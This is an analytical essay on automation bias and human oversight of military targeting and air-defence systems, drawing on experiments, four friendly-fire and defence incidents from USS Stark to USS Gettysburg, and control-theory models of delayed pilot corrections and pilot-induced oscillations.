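The hurried officer almost never misses a deadline and still overrules the machine on about one track in nine. But the team is right no more often than the machine alone, because the officer introduces about as many errors as he or she removes. An inspector could hardly tell the two officers apart by agreement rates alone, since the hurried officer agrees with the machine on 89% of tracks and the other on 86%. Planting some wrong recommendations and counting how many each officer catches would show which one is checking more effectively.

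Always agreeing with the machine can be a reasonable policy. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a targeting system that is 98% accurate and a gunner who is 88% accurate, and ask whether the gunner would question the system under fire. If the gunner's and the system's errors are independent and there are only two possible answers, they disagree on 13.5% of targets, and the system is right in 87% of those disagreements. A gunner who always defers to the system will therefore usually be right, but will catch none of its errors.

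Automation bias includes errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alarm sounded. More reliable automation may make this bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

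Approvals in real operations are hard to judge from outside. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) cites reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that proposes targets, spent little time reviewing its proposals. He warns that time constraints can make approval a mere procedure. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. Talbert calls the reporting contested and says his argument doesn't depend on it.

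He also separates automation bias from the earlier problem of software showing only its top target. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the crews could see contrary evidence but gave it too little weight. If the software has already removed the alternatives, even a careful officer can only approve or reject the one target shown, so seeing the other candidates would help more than extra time.

### Nine countries and one military academy

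Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use advice in a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to identify a pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds in which the features were partly or wholly hidden and they had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

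In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right. In a control condition, participants got no recommendation and could not change their answer.

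Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% as background increased, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. People switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human analyst, but they preferred the AI when the adviser was still in testing.

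However, the number of switched answers is a poor measure of automation bias because it includes both good and bad changes. Participants also averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, or about 53%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People who do little better than guessing have good reason to accept advice from a well-tested system.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier public survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They also measured errors directly, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

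Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all these AI rounds, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the public group. Among only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser was labelled as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the label made almost no difference to the public group.

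The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of the AI rounds. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more willing to take good advice. The data may not support this, because the rounds counted appear to include some in which the AI merely confirmed the person's first answer. Anyone who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Each of the 702 people did five easy rounds, and AI gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, so there would be about 1,560 easy AI rounds in total, which is close to the 1,592 that Kahn and colleagues count.

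The lower error rate among cadets is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. Cadets scored 77% in practice, compared with 52% for the public group, so they may have resisted bad advice because they were better at identifying aircraft. The adjustment for practice scores makes this explanation less likely, though five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The groups also answered three years apart, and many people first used AI chatbots during that time. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference.

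The survey can show whether people take account of an adviser's record and whether one group resists visible errors better than another, but not how often an officer would approve a false target in the last ten seconds of a response window. The time limit applied to the first identification, before any advice arrived, and neither study describes a limit for the final answer. Participants also committed to their own answer first, which many operators don't do. Half of the advice was wrong, so participants couldn't get used to a machine that was nearly always right. The experiments also couldn't detect errors of omission. These limits suggest caution about the low rate among cadets, since people may defer much more during a long, quiet watch with a reliable machine.

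### Training, explanations, delays and manual practice

Some evidence suggests that training helps. The cadets made fewer errors, and Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster after an earlier takeover in the same experiment. But the cadets' result doesn't isolate the effect of training, and the drivers' result concerns only speed. If the curve in the nine-country survey reflects cause and effect, a short introduction to AI might increase reliance by moving people from no knowledge to a little. Practice with the particular machine seems more promising than general instruction. Ryseff proposes putting prototypes into military exercises so that soldiers learn a system's strengths and weaknesses by working with it. He considers this approach promising but gives no measurements from military teams. Such exercises would need to include realistic machine failures, because a crew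 that sees only correct recommendations learns to approve them without checking.

Explanations have a weaker record. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people do three sets of tasks with help from an AI about as accurate as they were, with and without explanations. The AI's help let teams outperform both the person and the AI working alone, but explanations didn't increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved accuracy, but only where the AI alone outperformed both the human and the best team, so people could score better by deferring to it more.

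Ryseff gives two reasons for this pattern. First, people tend to believe a teammate who shows no sign of lying, and an AI never shows the usual human signs. Second, an explanation describes how the machine reached its answer, which doesn't help people who can't work out the right answer and is unnecessary for those who can. The second reason leaves out people who could find the answer if they knew where to look. An officer who reads "high-confidence hostile, based on speed and heading" learns little, but one who also sees that the track follows a civil air route has something to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that favours designs that prompt people to verify an output independently, and warns that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

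Forced delays are meant to give supervisors time for that checking. Talbert suggests hiding the machine's confidence score until an analyst has recorded a first judgement, and requiring a one-sentence reason before a strike. He also wants challenging a target to take no more effort than approving it, since people will approve by default if approval takes one click and a challenge takes five. These proposals fit what psychologists know about anchoring, the influence of a number seen before making a judgement. But Talbert doesn't report a trial of them, and he expects people under pressure to find workarounds and give reasons only as a formality. A minimum time, such as the five seconds that some propose, makes officers wait but doesn't ensure that they check the target.

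Delays also use up the response window. If a track arrives every 25 seconds, as in the earlier example, five extra seconds per decision would keep the officer constantly busy, and the queue would grow without limit. Talbert accepts that missile defence must give up some safeguards, but would keep the friction for deliberate strikes, where a few more minutes do little harm and a mistake may be irreversible.

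Regular manual practice should keep operators from losing their skill. Jatho and Kroll compare a gunner who relies on automatic target recognition to a driver who can no longer find the way without satellite navigation. Both are expected to notice the machine's mistakes but rarely do the task unaided. Even with practice, an officer who classified tracks by hand last week may still be out of the loop tonight, without a current picture of the sky. Endsley and Kiris's results suggest that leaving part of the task to the officer during the watch might help.

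Targeting by hand takes attention away from other work. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), twelve professional pilots had to track, monitor and attack targets in a simulator. They made larger tracking errors when they did all the targeting by hand than when the computer found and identified the target, whether the pilot or the computer then released the weapon.

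Sometimes a skilled person should stay off the controls. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle for a safe climb and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots must stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely. They can do so for the few seconds a launch lasts, but an air-defence officer would have to monitor a system that closely for hours.

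## Response windows in air defence: four incidents

Ships and air-defence batteries have automatic modes, in which a person can at most veto a shot, because some response windows close before a person could decide whether to fire. The Phalanx, a radar-controlled gun on many warships, destroys missiles that come within about a mile (Los Angeles Times, *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*). A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that mile in five or six seconds. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system, usually has longer for each target but may face many at once. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, describes Patriot's operation in the Iraq war as largely automatic and says heavy missile attacks would require such a design.

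Crews arm these weapons through two settings. The first is the engagement mode. A Phalanx engages nothing in standby mode. In manual mode it finds and tracks targets but a person has to fire, and in automatic mode it fires by itself. The second setting blocks or releases the weapon regardless of mode. A Phalanx crew blocks it with "hold fire", and a Patriot crew can do so by keeping the launchers on standby.

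Once an automatic mode is running, a person can still order a hold, change the mode or take the launchers offline, but someone has to notice that the target is wrong and act before the launch. That is unlikely in five or six seconds, so whoever arms a Phalanx has largely decided in advance to fire.

### USS Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi Mirage F-1 fighter hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet anti-ship missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of the crew. Stark never fired a weapon. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, and the U.S. Navy (2018) released his report with almost all of the opinions and many of the findings blacked out. The chronology is still mostly legible (times are local and approximate):

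- **20:15.** The captain learns that an Iraqi aircraft is flying south. He tells the tactical action officer, who runs the watch and fights the ship in his absence, to keep a close eye on it.
- **20:50.** The Phalanx operator leaves for the toilet without telling the tactical action officer.
- **20:58.** The captain goes to his cabin.
- **21:01.** Stark's own radar picks up the jet.
- **21:03.** With the jet 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asks permission to warn it by radio. The tactical action officer answers, "No, wait".
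- **21:05.** The jet turns towards Stark at 32.5 miles. Nobody in the operations room notices.
- **21:07.** The jet fires its first missile. The tactical action officer sees the turn, orders a radio warning and has someone call the captain, who can't be found. An ensign goes to operate the weapons console and has to ask the executive officer, the ship's second-in-command, to get out of the chair.
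- **21:08.** The jet fires again. Stark sends two radio warnings, and a sailor spends about 45 seconds arming the launchers for chaff, which is meant to decoy missiles.
- **21:09.** A lookout reports an inbound missile, but the report doesn't reach the tactical action officer. The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later.

The crew ran out of time even though they had started with enough. The response window was eight minutes, counted from the first contact on Stark's own radar, and longer if counted from the position reports of another ship, USS Coontz. The jet came within the Exocet's nominal range of 38 miles at about 21:04, after the radar operator had asked to warn the jet.

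Stark's watch knew that the jet was an Iraqi F-1 but misjudged what it would do. No machine misidentified anything. The ship's automatic radar tracker was out of order, but an operator followed the jet by hand. The watch expected the jet to pass harmlessly and prepared to collect data for a routine report, although a briefing had warned that indiscriminate attack was a significant danger. The captain also believed that the ship was at a higher state of alert than the watch did.

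The Phalanx setting made this misjudgement more dangerous. Sharp found that the gun was in standby throughout the attack, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* states that the crew placed it in standby at about 21:08. The captain said he had it in a manual mode, according to the Los Angeles Times, but even in that mode somebody would have had to fire it.

Automatic mode might have saved the ship, but the gun's condition makes this uncertain. The gun had intermittently failed one of its tests because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not test-fired it since 22 March. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes Sharp's conclusion that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly, but that conclusion covers all of Stark's defences, not only the gun.

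Iraqi and American investigators disagreed about where the ship was. Iraq said that Stark was inside a war zone declared by Iran, where the pilot felt free to attack. The American side put it 10 to 15 miles outside the zone, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987), while Sharp's report gives 20. The ship's location affects who was to blame, but it doesn't change what the crew could have done after 21:01.

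### USS Vincennes, 1988

Less than fourteen months later, on 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the same gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The attack on Stark had influenced the shootdown. Rules revised after that attack emphasised that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, listed the memory of Stark among the pressures on the crew.

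Vincennes was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system tracked many targets at once and recorded radar data, which investigators could compare with the crew's reports. Part of the dispute concerns IFF (identification friend or foe), in which a ship sends a radio query and an aircraft's transponder replies with a code.

| Time (GMT) | What the system recorded | What the crew reported or did |
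|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Contact at 47 nautical miles, ordinary Mode III code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III only | An operator sees a military code and reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 miles, about 7,000 feet, climbing | Vincennes announces that it will fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain holds fire because the aircraft shows no radar emissions |
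| 06:53 | 16 to 14 miles, 11,230 to 12,000 feet, climbing | Crew members report that it is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, climbing | The captain has turned the firing key, and missiles leave the ship |
| 06:54 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

Humans approved the missile launch. The captain, Will Rogers, had to turn a key, and another crew member had to press a "firing authorize" button. The one working Phalanx was in automatic mode with hold fire on and played no part.

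Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so it was people who labelled the airliner a fighter. The label probably came from a misleading IFF reply. The operator had set the interrogator to listen at the distance of Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airfield, and had to adjust the setting by hand as the airliner flew away. If he didn't, he may have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground, helped by weather that carried signals unusually far. The investigators found this plausible but could not verify it.

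The altitude error is harder to explain, because the correct figure was on the consoles. A team of medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that a man already certain he was watching an attack may have misperceived data that didn't fit. The captain's adviser on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the readout in front of him, and testified that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable. This is almost the reverse of automation bias, since the crew trusted one another's reports over the correct data on their consoles. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

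Part of the fault lay in the display. The large screens the captain watched couldn't show altitude in real time, so checking it meant turning to a smaller readout, which he usually left to his operators. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to modify the displays.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much time the captain had. Fogarty counted about three minutes and 40 seconds from when the captain first became aware of the threat to his decision. General George Crist, who led US forces in the region, put the true decision window at less than a minute. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the captain had less than five minutes. The recorded times also conflict. Crist gave seven minutes and five seconds from detection to the decision to fire, and Fogarty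 gave seven minutes and eight seconds from detection to impact. Together, these figures leave three seconds between the decision and impact, but at its recorded speed the airliner needed about 19 seconds to fly the two miles it covered between launch and impact.

Crist and Crowe also disagreed about how much the altitude report had mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal and censured the adviser. Crowe thought it probably hadn't been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had come from a military airfield and wasn't answering warnings. He recommended withdrawing the censure, and Carlucci agreed. The published report omits names and most of the rules of engagement, so outsiders can't check whether those rules would still have permitted the shot.

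I find Crist more persuasive on the narrower point. The false descent reports ran through the last minute and forty seconds, and a glance would have exposed them. I am less sure that a correct report would have stopped Rogers. At least two people aboard USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, took the same aircraft for a civilian flight. Their captain judged it no threat, though partly because it wasn't heading for his ship and because he doubted that an F-14 could do much against ships.

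### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot batteries went to Iraq mainly to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board reports that they engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and that eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. The batteries also fired at two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. The board's full report is classified, and its public summary has no second-by-second timeline. The board also found that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

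The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery was allowed to fire on such missiles in self-defence. The Tornado's IFF had failed. According to Breaking Defense, Patriot batteries were then in automatic mode and fired unless a human overrode them. The British defence ministry, quoted in The Register (2004), blamed inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology to make decisions and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft. These accounts leave it unclear how much of a decision any person made, but in either case the crew did not correct the misclassification.

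The Army then tried to put people back in control. According to Breaking Defense, it left the automatic engagement mode running, so that batteries could keep tracking threats, but put the launchers on standby. On 2 April a false track appeared to show an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "bring your launchers to ready", meaning that crews should prepare to fire. The launchers reconnected to a computer that was still in automatic mode, and the computer fired the missiles. They killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier.

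The default was to hold fire while the launchers were on standby and to shoot as soon as they became ready. The officer had decision authority and used it, but he didn't know what his order would authorise. With more time to examine the track, he might have recognised that the missile was false, but he would not have learned how the two settings interacted.

*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports on an Army briefing that recommended operating Patriot manually and avoiding "autonomous fire units". The phrase probably refers to batteries cut off from their headquarters, which is what Patriot crews mean by "autonomous", rather than batteries that fire by themselves. Isolation was a problem for Patriot batteries, which the Defense Science Board describes as often "very much alone", with weak links even to their own battalions.

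The panel also found that operators had been trained to trust software suited to a different war. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, more than 4,000 for each ballistic missile engaged, so even rare errors could account for a large share of the software's targets. If the software mistook one sortie in 20,000 for a missile, it would produce about two false targets beside the nine real ones, and about 18% of its targets would be friendly aircraft. At one error in 1,000 sorties, the share would be about 82%. These figures are illustrative because many sorties never came near a battery and others may have passed several.

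John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, traces part of the problem to software inherited from a system for stopping nuclear missiles, where nearly every contact would be hostile and missing one could kill millions. That software was biased towards shooting, which is dangerous in a crowded sky. The Defense Science Board proposed more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. Hawley puts more weight on expertise, because he thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The second shootdown supports his view, since it happened just after the Army had increased human control.

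### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea, shooting one down and narrowly missing the other. The crew of the downed jet survived. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship had arrived in the region four days earlier. Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023.

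Within hours of the strike group's first attack on Yemen, the Houthis replied with drones and cruise missiles, sooner than the crew had expected, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The carrier's defensive fighters were ordered to return. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that, at about the same time, the watch in Gettysburg's operations room changed, a helicopter landing reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar, and both the ship's IFF and the radar on an airborne early-warning plane malfunctioned. Several members of the watch had not understood when the aircraft would leave or return.

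The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new watch didn't know about the IFF fault and that the returning fighters appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. The crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. However, the investigators found "multiple data points" that should have shown the aircraft to be friendly, so the missing identification only partly explains the crew's mistake.

A person seems to have controlled each launch. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire on it, according to a Business Insider account that Ubirata Online republished. On that evidence, Gettysburg resembles Vincennes more than the Tornado case, because people on both ships approved shots at targets they had misidentified.

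The ship's IFF problems were known before the incident. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites an account that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. Air Force Times reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and jets share positions, had been degraded for weeks, and that the strike group had left the IFF failures essentially unaddressed. Task & Purpose reports that a system for locating friendly participants was also deficient. A crew that sees "unknown" many times a day for technical reasons should give the label little weight, but each new watch can do this only if it learns about the fault.

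The Navy's summary puts more emphasis on people than on equipment. In the statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blames too little training with the strike group, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that crew members did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of 45 days. These explanations are compatible with the equipment faults, because a crew that rarely works with the carrier's aircraft has less practice in recognising them when IFF fails.

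### What a faster decision would have changed

The table separates the causes, with the two Patriot shootdowns apart because the settings differed.

| Incident | Too little time | Wrong machine classification | Wrong human reading of correct data | Poor default or setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | Only at the end | No | Yes, expected a harmless pass | Yes, Phalanx in stand-by |
| Vincennes | Partly, during a gun battle | No, but a misleading IFF reply | Yes, climb reported as descent | Minor, IFF range set by hand |
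| Patriot, Tornado | Not established | Yes, anti-radiation missile | Not established | Yes, automatic fire |
| Patriot, F/A-18 | Not established | Yes, ballistic missile | No, misunderstood the launchers' state | Yes, "ready" released automatic fire |
| Gettysburg | Partly, after a raid | No, contacts shown as unknown | Yes, missed signs of friendly aircraft | Known IFF fault not passed on |

In three of the four incidents, the crew's mistake was to act. Stark's crew failed to act, and a quicker response would probably have helped if it had begun with the radio warning at 21:03. On Vincennes, the adviser wanted to fire at 20 miles, but the captain, Rogers, waited. Firing then would have shot down the same airliner about a minute and a half earlier. The delay didn't save it because the crew used the time to repeat a false report instead of checking it. Gettysburg's crew spared the third aircraft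 by not firing. In the F/A-18 case, the launchers responded to "ready" before anyone could correct the misunderstanding.

In automatic mode, Phalanx might have protected Stark even with its operator's chair empty, but Breaking Defense blames automatic fire for the Tornado shootdown. Requiring approval would have given the Tornado's crew another chance to survive, but approval did not protect Flight 655 or the F/A-18s that Gettysburg fired on.

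Four incidents chosen because they went badly can't show how often such teams fail. That would require counting the encounters that ended well, which are rarely investigated. In the month before Flight 655, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military planes and two to airliners. Those figures help explain why a crew would expect a silent contact to be military, but they don't show how many of the 150 challenges came close to a mistaken launch.

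## How delay makes a human's corrections oscillate

In the four air-defence incidents, each crew had to decide whether to fire. Other military tasks, such as flying a drone or sending supplies where they are running short, consist of many small corrections. A correction can arrive well within the response window and still do harm if it responds to an error that has since changed.

Suppose a planner ashore is trying to keep an uncrewed boat on a straight patrol line. Every minute the planner reads how far the boat is off the line and orders it to move back by that distance, but each reading is one minute old. A gust pushes the boat 10 metres to the right. The first reading still shows it on the line, so the planner does nothing. The next shows 10 metres, and the planner's order puts the boat back on the line. A minute later the reading still shows 10 metres, so the planner repeats the order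 and sends the boat 10 metres to the left. The error runs 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and then repeats. With up-to-date readings, the first order would have removed the error permanently.

In symbols, the error x in the next minute is:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

The gain, k, is how much of the reported error the planner corrects. At k = 1 the planner corrects all of it, and at k = 0.25 a quarter of it.

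| Gain (k) | Error in metres, minute by minute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10, 10, 7.5, 5, 3.1, 1.9, 1.1 | Returns to the line without crossing it |
| 0.5 | 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.3 | Swings that fade |
| 1 | 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 | Swings that never end |
| 1.2 | 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1 | Swings that grow |

The safe gains can be found from solutions in which the error is multiplied by a constant factor z every minute. For these solutions, the rule becomes z² − z + k = 0, so z = (1 ± √(1 − 4k))/2. If k is above zero but no more than 0.25, both values of z lie between 0 and 1, and the error shrinks without swinging. If k is larger, z is a complex number, so the error swings from side to side. The size of the swings is multiplied by √k each minute, so they fade if k is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

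Two controllers that each work well alone can therefore fail together, even when they share a target. Suppose the boat's own software and the planner work from the same delayed readings, and each corrects 60% of the error. Either alone would bring the boat back after a few shrinking swings, but together they correct 120% of the error, and the swings grow by about 10% a minute.

The planner could safely correct the full error by subtracting from the reading any ordered moves it doesn't yet reflect. After ordering a move of 10 metres left, the planner would order nothing more while the reading still showed the old 10-metre error. But this works only if the planner knows about every correction in progress, including the software's.

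### The crossover model

A pilot corrects continuously instead of once a minute. The crossover model, developed by the engineer Duane McRuer, treats the pilot and the aircraft as one control loop. Trained pilots adapt to what they fly, for example by anticipating more when an aircraft responds sluggishly. As a result, pilot and aircraft together behave in roughly the same way across many aircraft. They reduce an error at a rate proportional to the error τ seconds earlier:

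dx/dt = −ω·x(t − τ)

The delay τ includes the pilot's reaction time and any lag in the aircraft. With a gain ω of 3 radians per second and no delay, the pilot would remove 95% of an error in one second. Engineers usually write the path from error to correction, the "open loop", as ω·e^(−τs)/s, where 1/s stands for the build-up of corrections over time and e^(−τs) for the delay.

Suppose the aircraft's nose is swinging up and down. The build-up of corrections puts them a quarter of a swing behind, or 90°, and the delay adds another 57.3·ω·τ degrees. If the total reaches 180°, the pilot pushes the nose down just as it is already going down. The phase margin is what remains before that point:

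phase margin = 90° − 57.3·ω·τ

At ω = 3 and a delay of 0.25 seconds, the phase margin is 47°, so the swings fade. About 0.27 seconds of further delay would reduce the margin to zero. At a delay of 0.55 seconds, the margin is −4.5° and the swings grow. The pilot could stop the growth by reducing ω slightly, to 2.8, but would have to reduce it to about 1.4 to restore the original margin. That means correcting less than half as hard, which is difficult for a pilot who is close to the ground and sees the nose dropping.

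At the boundary between fading and growing swings, ω·τ equals π/2, so a full swing lasts 2π/ω = 4τ, four times the delay. Dividing the length of a swing in a flight recording by four therefore gives a rough estimate of the delay. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), a study requested by NASA, gives a typical range of 0.3 to 0.8 swings per second for pilots trying to cancel an error, which corresponds to delays of roughly 0.3 to 0.8 seconds.

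### What sets off the swings

Pilot-induced oscillations are sustained or growing swings of an aircraft that arise from the pilot's efforts to control it. The National Research Council prefers the term "pilot-involved" because it traces most severe cases to the aircraft's design. Mild oscillations are common while pilots learn a new aircraft, and usually stop when the pilot lets go of the stick. Dangerous ones tend to start suddenly in an aircraft that was flying well.

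A more demanding task can be enough to start the oscillation. US Navy testers were trying out a backup control system for the F-14 fighter that cut the maximum speed of its tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. They approached a tanker aircraft in careful stages, and the F-14 handled very well until it was about five feet from the refuelling basket. On contact it began to pitch violently and ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees. Recordings from a later test with a similar result showed that the pilot's stick movements had tripled in the last seconds, when the task changed from holding position on the tanker with an accuracy of feet to hitting the basket with an accuracy of inches.

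The slower tail made that extra effort dangerous. A control surface has a rate limit, the maximum speed at which its actuator can move it. Small stick movements stay below that limit, and the surface follows almost at once. If the pilot demands slightly more, the surface moves at full speed but falls behind, and is still moving one way after the pilot has reversed the stick. For the pilot, this is the same as a sudden extra delay. In older aircraft, the stick often became harder to move, which warned the pilot. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, where electrical signals replace the mechanical link, the pilot may feel no change in the stick.

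Most recorded severe oscillations show rate limiting, but it isn't clear how often rate limiting starts them. An ordinary delay may make the swings grow until they reach the limit, or the limit itself may set them off, which fits the F-14 better. A National Research Council analysis using the crossover model supports the second explanation only for pilots who were already correcting very hard, with a phase margin below 20°. At ω = 3 rad/s, that margin allows less than 0.12 seconds of additional delay before the loop becomes unstable.

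Software can also change the gain while the pilot's behaviour stays the same. According to the National Research Council, increasing the total gain by about 50% in a demanding tracking task is enough to stop the swings from fading. Many fly-by-wire systems respond gently to small stick movements and more strongly to large ones. If the response becomes three times as steep beyond a certain point, a pilot who is already correcting hard can raise the total gain by 50% by moving the stick only a third further than that point.

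### The YF-22 crash and the second Gripen accident

On 25 April 1992 a test pilot in a YF-22, the prototype of the F-22 fighter, made two low passes over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base. On the second pass he turned on the afterburners and raised the landing gear. At about 40 feet the nose began to pitch up and down, and after four or five swings the aircraft hit the runway. The pilot got out safely, but the aircraft was destroyed.

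The pilot first thought something had broken, but investigators found no malfunction. When the gear came up, the software changed how strongly the aircraft responded to the stick. The YF-22 could also swivel its engine nozzles to help turn the nose, a feature its designers had tuned for recovering from extreme manoeuvres at high altitude. Test procedures required crews to turn it off at low altitude, but the flight test team had left it on. The pilot was therefore flying just above the ground in an aircraft much more sensitive than he expected.

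The recording shows that the control surfaces had reached their limits. The aircraft swung about 0.67 times per second, so each half-swing lasted 0.75 seconds. The tail needed 0.67 seconds of that to cover the 40 degrees between its extreme positions at its top speed of 60 degrees per second, so it was moving at full speed almost all the time.

The second accident of the Gripen, a Swedish fighter, shows how much delay a rate limit can add. During a public display in Stockholm, the pilot rolled sharply to level the wings, and his commands pushed the control surfaces to their position and speed limits. The stabilising software relied on the same surfaces and could no longer stabilise the aircraft. The effective delay between stick and pitch response rose from less than 0.1 seconds to about 0.8. At ω = 3, the additional 0.7 seconds would remove 120° of phase margin, more than the 90° available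 with no delay. The pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds, and nobody was hurt. The crossover model explains only part of this accident, because the aircraft eventually pitched up out of control instead of continuing to oscillate.

### Olympic Airways Flight 3838

On 14 September 1999, a Dassault Falcon 900B business jet carrying a Greek government delegation from Athens to Bucharest pitched violently for 24 seconds. The pitching killed seven passengers, including Greece's deputy foreign minister, but the jet landed with almost no structural damage.

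The trouble began with the control column's artificial feel. The Falcon's hydraulic controls don't pass the force of the air back to the pilot, so a device called the Arthur unit makes the column stiff at high speed and light at low speed. During the climb the unit failed in its light, low-speed setting, and a "PITCH FEEL" warning came on. The captain disconnected the autopilot, moved the column, judged the forces normal and reconnected the autopilot. The only checklist aboard was meant for training. The jet had had eight such warnings and failures between November 1995 and March 1999, but its maintainers had never referred the problem to Dassault.

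The failure had little effect while the autopilot was flying. During the descent the aircraft accelerated from 240 to 332 knots. Aerodynamic force rises with the square of airspeed, so each degree of elevator (the tail surface that pitches the nose) came to have almost twice the effect. The control column still took as little force to move as it did at low speed.

Just above 15,000 feet the captain moved the column against the autopilot, and the autopilot disconnected. Investigators from Romania's Civil Aviation Inspectorate thought he had fallen back on habits from the Boeing 737-400, on which he had far more experience. On that aircraft a similar push could leave the autopilot partly engaged. In the last second or so before it disconnected, the autopilot had moved the horizontal stabiliser, which balances the aircraft in pitch, towards nose-down. It had also changed mode, for reasons the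 investigators could not determine.

The nose was starting to drop, and the control column now moved far more easily than the captain expected at that speed. He pulled with the force a stiff column would need, the nose rose too far, and he pushed it back down. The flight recorder shows ten swings, and the third was the largest. The load on the aircraft went above +4 g and below −3 g, beyond its design limits of +2.6 g and −1 g. Passengers without seat belts hit the ceiling. The captain reduced engine power during the fifth swing and recovered control after the tenth by holding a steady pull.

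The swings lasted 2.4 seconds on average, which by the rule of four corresponds to a delay of about 0.6 seconds between an error and its effective correction. This estimate is rough because the gain changed as the aircraft slowed and the captain altered his technique. The autopilot had masked the change in the aircraft's response, and control then passed all at once to a pilot who had not been flying by hand. The autopilot and the captain were not working against each other throughout the 24 seconds.

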